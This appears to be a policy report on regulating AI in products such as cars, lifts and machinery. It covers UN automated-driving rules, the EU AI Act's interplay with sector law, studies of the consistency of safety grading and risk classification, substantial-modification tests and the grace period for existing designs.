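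In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving themselves. The rules come in two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries belong to different agreements. The first is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The second is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the agreement behind the second version is then expected to begin adopting some or all of the text, or explain why it cannot.

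The rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must submit a safety case, have an audited safety management system, show that its simulations and other tests are credible, record safety data and monitor the vehicles on the road. The working group's co-chair explained that the drafts rely more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting records reproduced in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

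This approach suits the variety of traffic, but it is harder for the approval authority to apply. Judging a safety case takes specialists who can find the weak step in a long argument, whereas a technician can measure a braking distance. Earlier UN guidance, UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), also limits learning after sale by requiring renewed certification before AI updates significantly change certified functions.

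Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the Regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* also expected January, but UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the June vote.

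### How the AI Act reaches cars and aircraft

The AI Act lists vehicle and aviation laws in Section B of Annex I, so the detailed requirements for high-risk AI must come from the sector's own law, as with machinery. The Commission has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components for cars and aircraft.

This work has begun in aviation. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and the July 2026 amending law also changed the EU's main aviation regulation. UN rules are a likely route for cars because, as the European Commission (2025) notes in a proposal, EU approval law incorporates UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation. The EU also has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which cover vehicles in predefined areas, vehicles on fixed routes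 and automated valet parking.

ERTICO (2026), a European partnership for transport technology, lists vehicle safety components among the products whose high-risk duties begin in August 2028. However, a carmaker's detailed duties depend on when lawmakers add them to vehicle law, so a carmaker could easily misread the listing.

The high-risk class does not replace the industry's grades. Two AI functions in the same car could both be high-risk under the Act, but if one is graded A and the other D under ISO 26262, engineers would need much more evidence for the second.

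### How consistently experts assign grades

Khastgir and colleagues asked 12 functional safety specialists to grade two faults in the driverless pod, which had an emergency stop button but no steering wheel or pedals. The specialists worked in three groups of four, and some changed groups between rounds. For the last two rounds, the researchers gave them rules for rating severity and controllability from factors such as speed and time to collision.

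| Round | Rules provided? | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes without reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different grades | Three different grades |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two grades apart | A, A and A |

In the second round, all three groups rated the collision S3, but one group graded it QM and the other two graded it C. The difference came entirely from their exposure and controllability ratings. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they were sure everybody would choose E4, but the exposure ratings varied widely. Controllability ratings differed more with the rules than without them. The groups had made different assumptions about the pod, and they also attributed their disagreements to experience, training and national culture.

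Even the agreement in the last round was partly a coincidence. One group rated the braking fault S2 and the others rated it S1, but differences in their other ratings cancelled this out. The standard's table in effect adds the ratings together, so experts can reach the same grade while disagreeing about why a fault is dangerous.

In this small exercise, each round lasted 25 minutes, and participants had little information about the pod and had to assume that a standard for passenger cars applied to it. A real team would know its product far better and would probably agree more often. But it would also have a reason to choose a low grade. Khastgir and colleagues note that carmakers try to keep grades down to save development costs.

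Controllability is the easiest rating to check, because it is a claim about how many people can avoid harm. *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* (2015) compared the judgements of 15 experts with those of 49 ordinary test subjects in seven simulated situations. An assessor could ask for a similar trial. If 29 randomly chosen drivers all avoided harm, the result would support a C2 rating with 95 per cent confidence, and a C1 rating would take 299 drivers, by the same arithmetic as for failure-free testing.

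### Using grades in law

With grades, lawmakers can match duties to the level of danger and reward partial improvements in safety. A carmaker that limits the steering force, for example, can get a lower grade and do less work. The AI Act has only one high-risk class, so a safer design lowers a system's classification only if it takes the system out of that class altogether.

A drawback of grading is that it creates more boundaries to dispute. ISO 26262 has four, while the AI Act has one. Confusing B with C changes how much testing a function gets, which may be tolerable. Confusing QM with A changes whether the standard imposes any requirements, and for both faults, some workshop groups chose QM while others chose A or higher. Lawmakers who use grades therefore face much the same problem at the bottom of the scale as they do with a single line.

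Because manufacturers assign these grades themselves, lawmakers could use a simpler test to decide who needs an outside assessment, such as the kind of product and the worst injury it could cause. The grades could then determine how much evidence the assessor demands. The assessor should check the ratings before the evidence, starting with any that assume a person will step in.

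## Checking a classification and revising it when the product changes

The workshop groups that graded the driverless pod could compare their answers, but a provider that classifies an AI system under the AI Act usually works alone. People outside the company might not look at its classification until something goes wrong.

### How often classifications are right

Nobody knows how often providers classify their systems correctly. Measuring this would require a set of real systems whose correct class is beyond dispute, but courts have not settled any cases because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Researchers have measured related things, such as how many systems seem to be high-risk and where people have difficulty with classification.

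The two earliest studies are now mostly of historical interest, because they used drafts of the Act. The appliedAI Initiative (2023), in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, sorted 106 systems used in company departments such as marketing and human resources. It judged 19 to be high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited, and could not decide on the other 42. The high-risk share could therefore have been from 18 to 58 per cent. It was unclear, for example, whether software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance is a component of that machine, and whether AI still counts as a safety component if a backup would prevent the harm.

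In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and Sesing-Wagenpfeil (2023) applied the Commission's original proposal to a collection of German AI products and projects. They estimated that the Act would regulate about 30 per cent of them, though the collection was not representative. They published their data so that others could repeat the analysis whenever the law changed.

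*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, published by the appliedAI Institute for Europe in 2026, is the largest study of the Act as adopted in 2024. It covers 628 German start-ups with 2,451 AI uses. Five language models voted on the class of each use, two people checked the results, and the study counted each start-up under its riskiest use. The reviewers could not classify 69 start-ups because the law was unclear or public descriptions left out essential details. Of the other 559 start-ups, 142 (25.4 per cent) had at least one high-risk use.

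The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to be high-risk. The Institute concludes that this was wrong, at least for German start-ups, but it counted companies rather than applications. The average start-up had about four uses, so if 7 per cent of uses were high-risk and spread at random, about a quarter of start-ups would have at least one. High-risk uses probably cluster in certain companies, so the true share of uses is likely to be above 7 per cent, but it could still fall within the Commission's range.

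The study also shows how the reviewers changed the models' labels.

| Final class after human review | Models' label: high-risk | Models' label: transparency duties | Models' label: low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties only | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The reviewers kept the models' label for 501 start-ups, or 89.6 per cent. Of the 58 labels they changed, they lowered 57 and raised one, and they never moved a start-up into the high-risk class. The models may have erred towards higher-risk labels. But the reviewers saw each label before they judged it, so automation bias could also have led them to accept some low-risk labels too easily.

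Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, tested a language model that looked up passages of the Act before classifying 339 descriptions of AI systems, 86 of them high-risk. Of the systems the model labelled high-risk, 82 per cent were high-risk (a precision of 0.82), and it found 88 per cent of all the high-risk systems (a recall of 0.88). It therefore found about 76 high-risk systems, missed about 10 and wrongly labelled about 17 others high-risk.

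These results probably overstate the model's accuracy. Another language model wrote each description to fit a given class, and the researchers treated that class as the correct answer. Real manuals are seldom so clear. High-risk systems also made up a quarter of the test. If they made up a tenth and the model erred at the same rates, only about 59 per cent of its high-risk labels would be correct.

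#### Whether people agree with one another

None of these studies reports how often two people independently put the same system in the same class. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions*, a 2024 study of AI in phones and wearables, two researchers classified 138 uses by hand, but the published 85 per cent agreement is between them and a language model. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) measures agreement between people, but they sorted the Act's requirements rather than AI systems. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If there were three equally common categories, that would mean two raters agreed about 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was weakest where the raters needed the most judgement. People with similar training can also agree on a wrong answer.

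Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, watched 11 employees of a large company classify their own AI systems with a web tool, and then had 67 others use it unobserved. Of the 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned the one about whether product law requires a third-party assessment. The observed group also struggled with the term "safety component". Machinery law defines it differently from the AI Act, so an engineer who knows only the machinery definition could misclassify a system without noticing. The study measured difficulty and confidence rather than accuracy, so the 46 people who reported no difficulty may also have made mistakes.

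### Four mistakes and the documents that reveal them

The examples in this table are invented.

| Mistake | Example | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the purpose too narrowly | The manual presents a lift door controller as a way to shorten waiting times, while the brochure promises that it protects passengers | Brochures, sales presentations and customer contracts, read beside the manual |
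| Leaving out a way of failing | The analysis covers a camera that stops working, but not one that overlooks a child | The failure analysis, compared with test records, complaints and accident reports |
| Judging a component apart from its product | A supplier sells battery software as an analytics tool, and a manufacturer uses its output to disconnect overheating batteries | Circuit and interface diagrams, and the product manufacturer's risk assessment |
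| Using another law's definition | An engineer decides that a built-in detector is not a safety component because nobody sells it separately | The provider's written reasons for the classification, if it kept any |

Wording the intended purpose too narrowly is the most tempting of these mistakes. In *High-risk AI systems*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, calls the intended purpose a decisive factor. An inspector who suspects this mistake can use the failure test instead.

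Judging a component apart from its product is often an honest mistake. The appliedAI Institute could not classify one real battery analytics platform because the answer depended on whether customers used it for a safety function, which the supplier may not know either.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires a manufacturer to keep its technical documentation for at least ten years. If that documentation includes source code, an authority can request the code when it needs it to check compliance. But the Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand, which does not describe a neural network's parameters well. An inspector checking whether a detector overlooks children would learn more from the test records.

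### Who can challenge the provider

Market surveillance authorities can challenge a classification, and anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to them. If a notified body examines the product, it can also disagree with the provider and refuse a certificate.

For the uses listed in Annex III, the Act has a procedure for disputes over classification. A provider that relies on the exception in Article 6(3) for systems without significant risk must write down its assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, shortened the registration form but kept both duties. Under Article 80, an authority that doubts that the exception applies can evaluate the classification itself. If it finds the system high-risk, the provider must make the system comply with the rules, and faces a fine if it misclassified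 the system to avoid them.

Article 80 does not cover AI in products. If a lift company decides that its door controller is not a safety component, the AI Act does not require it to register the controller or record its reasons. The authority responsible for lifts would have to use the procedures in lift law, or the AI Act's general procedure for dangerous systems if lift law had no equivalent. The authority could order the company to comply, but it would first have to discover the problem, perhaps through an accident. Machinery is now in Section B of Annex I, and disputes about it fall entirely under machinery law.

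The amending law also makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for many AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. AI in Annex I products is an exception, so national authorities remain responsible even if a manufacturer puts its own language model into a product.

Oddly, the paperwork is lighter for products, where a wrong classification can kill someone. Product law already requires a risk assessment, which contains much of what an inspector needs, but a manufacturer can write one without explaining why its AI is not a safety component. Lawmakers could require a short written explanation. This would add little work because the provider has to decide the question anyway.

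### One software update under two tests

A change to the product may invalidate its classification and certificate, even if both were valid before. Both laws use the term "substantial modification" for a change large enough to require a new assessment, but they define the term differently.

Under the AI Act, a change after sale is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

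Suppose a company uses the same neural network to detect people in lift doorways and near robot arms. Customers complain about needless stops, so the company retrains the network and sends out an update that it had not planned at the time of sale. Needless stops fall from 4 in 100 to 1 in 100, but the network now misses 3 people in 10,000 instead of 1. The company promised in its documentation that there would be no more than 2 misses in 10,000.

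| Question | Lift door, under the AI Act | Robot arm, under the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Was the change planned? | No | No |
| What does it affect? | Compliance, because accuracy is below the documented level | Safety, because an existing risk has increased |
| Is anything more needed? | No | Yes, a need for new guards or similar measures |
| Is it substantial? | Yes | Only if the remedy is, for example, an extra scanner connected to the safety controls |

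If the company can make the arm safe again by slowing it down, the update is not a substantial modification under machinery law, even though the network has become just as unreliable as the one in the lift. The extra condition suits mechanical changes, such as a stronger motor that needs a higher fence, better than software changes, because software faults are often fixed with more software. The manufacturer must still correct arms that no longer comply, and new arms sold with the update must meet the requirements in full. But the definition would not require a new assessment of the arms already in factories.

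The laws also differ on what counts as planned. Under the AI Act, a change counts only if it was planned in the initial assessment, much like under the FDA's change control plans. For systems that keep learning, the provider must determine the changes and their effect on performance in advance, so retraining that causes an unexpected loss of accuracy would not be exempt, even if the retraining itself was planned. The Machinery Regulation does not specify when the manufacturer must make the plan or where to record it. Read literally, it might exempt every update a manufacturer issues, since manufacturers plan their updates. It makes more sense to require that the plan existed when the machine was sold, and an assessor should ask for a dated copy.

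### When somebody else becomes the provider

The company that changes a system is often not the one that made it. Article 25 of the AI Act lists three ways in which a distributor, customer or other third party takes over the provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

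For example, a lift company might buy a camera system sold for counting passengers and use it to decide when the doors may close. The camera system now protects people, so the lift company becomes its provider and has to meet all the high-risk requirements. It would struggle to do this alone, since it did not train the model.

The amended Article 25 therefore requires the original provider to give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, a description of the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and access for testing. The original provider can be fined if it does not, but it is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the manual is enough, and many suppliers will probably include it. The lift company would then have to negotiate for the information or choose another camera.

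Machinery law has a similar rule, under which a business that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties.

#### Multi-purpose systems and agents in products

A customer does not change a system's purpose by using it for something the provider already presented as possible. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system marketed for almost any use has high-risk uses among its purposes from the start, so the original provider must meet the high-risk duties unless all its materials clearly and consistently limit those uses. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

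The draft's general principles do not single out AI agents, and according to Nannini and colleagues, neither the Act nor the draft standards treats "agent" as a legal category. An agent built into a product must therefore go through the ordinary steps of Article 6(1). A manufacturer that sells a product under its own name with a high-risk agent as a safety component is normally the agent's provider, even if another company supplied the language model. The Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier commits to providing the necessary information and access. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

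Keeping an agent correctly classified is harder than classifying it once. An update can give an agent more dangerous tools, as with the factory agent that was later allowed to restart machines. An agent can also change without an update, by accumulating memories and adjusting to feedback. Nannini and colleagues say it is particularly difficult to distinguish expected adaptation from substantial modification, and note that the AI Office had published no guidance on this by early 2026. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts.

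A manufacturer can catch many of the changes that could affect an agent's classification by keeping a dated list of the agent's tools and permissions, and checking the classification again whenever the list grows. Changes in the agent's behavior are harder to detect when its permissions stay the same, and finding them requires repeating the original tests at regular intervals.

### The grace period for models already on sale

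Under Article 111(2), a lift company that first sells an AI door controller in July 2028 can keep selling the same design without meeting the AI Act's requirements until it significantly changes that design. If it made the controller for ten years and each unit lasted 20 years, some passengers in 2058 would depend on a controller that never had to meet those requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, 2 August 2030.

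Lift law still applies to these controllers, but the exemption discourages improvements. Suppose the company could retrain the controller so that it missed half as many passengers. If that counted as a significant change, the safer version would have to meet all the new requirements, while the old one could stay on sale without meeting them. Some companies would postpone the improvement to avoid the cost. A study for the Commission, cited by the appliedAI Institute, estimated that compliance would cost a company with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in the first year.

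The law does not define a significant change. Recital 39 of the amending law first describes the exemption as lasting while the design "remains unchanged", then refers to "any significant change". Correcting a typing error in a menu should not end the exemption, but retraining a network might. A controller that learns after sale is even harder to assess, because its behaviour can change considerably while its design stays the same. It could arguably keep the exemption for longer than one whose manufacturer tests and releases each improvement.

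Lawmakers could exempt changes that only reduce risk, but companies and regulators would then argue over which changes qualified. A final deadline for all systems, like the one for public authorities, would be easier to enforce and would give companies less reason to put off improvements.
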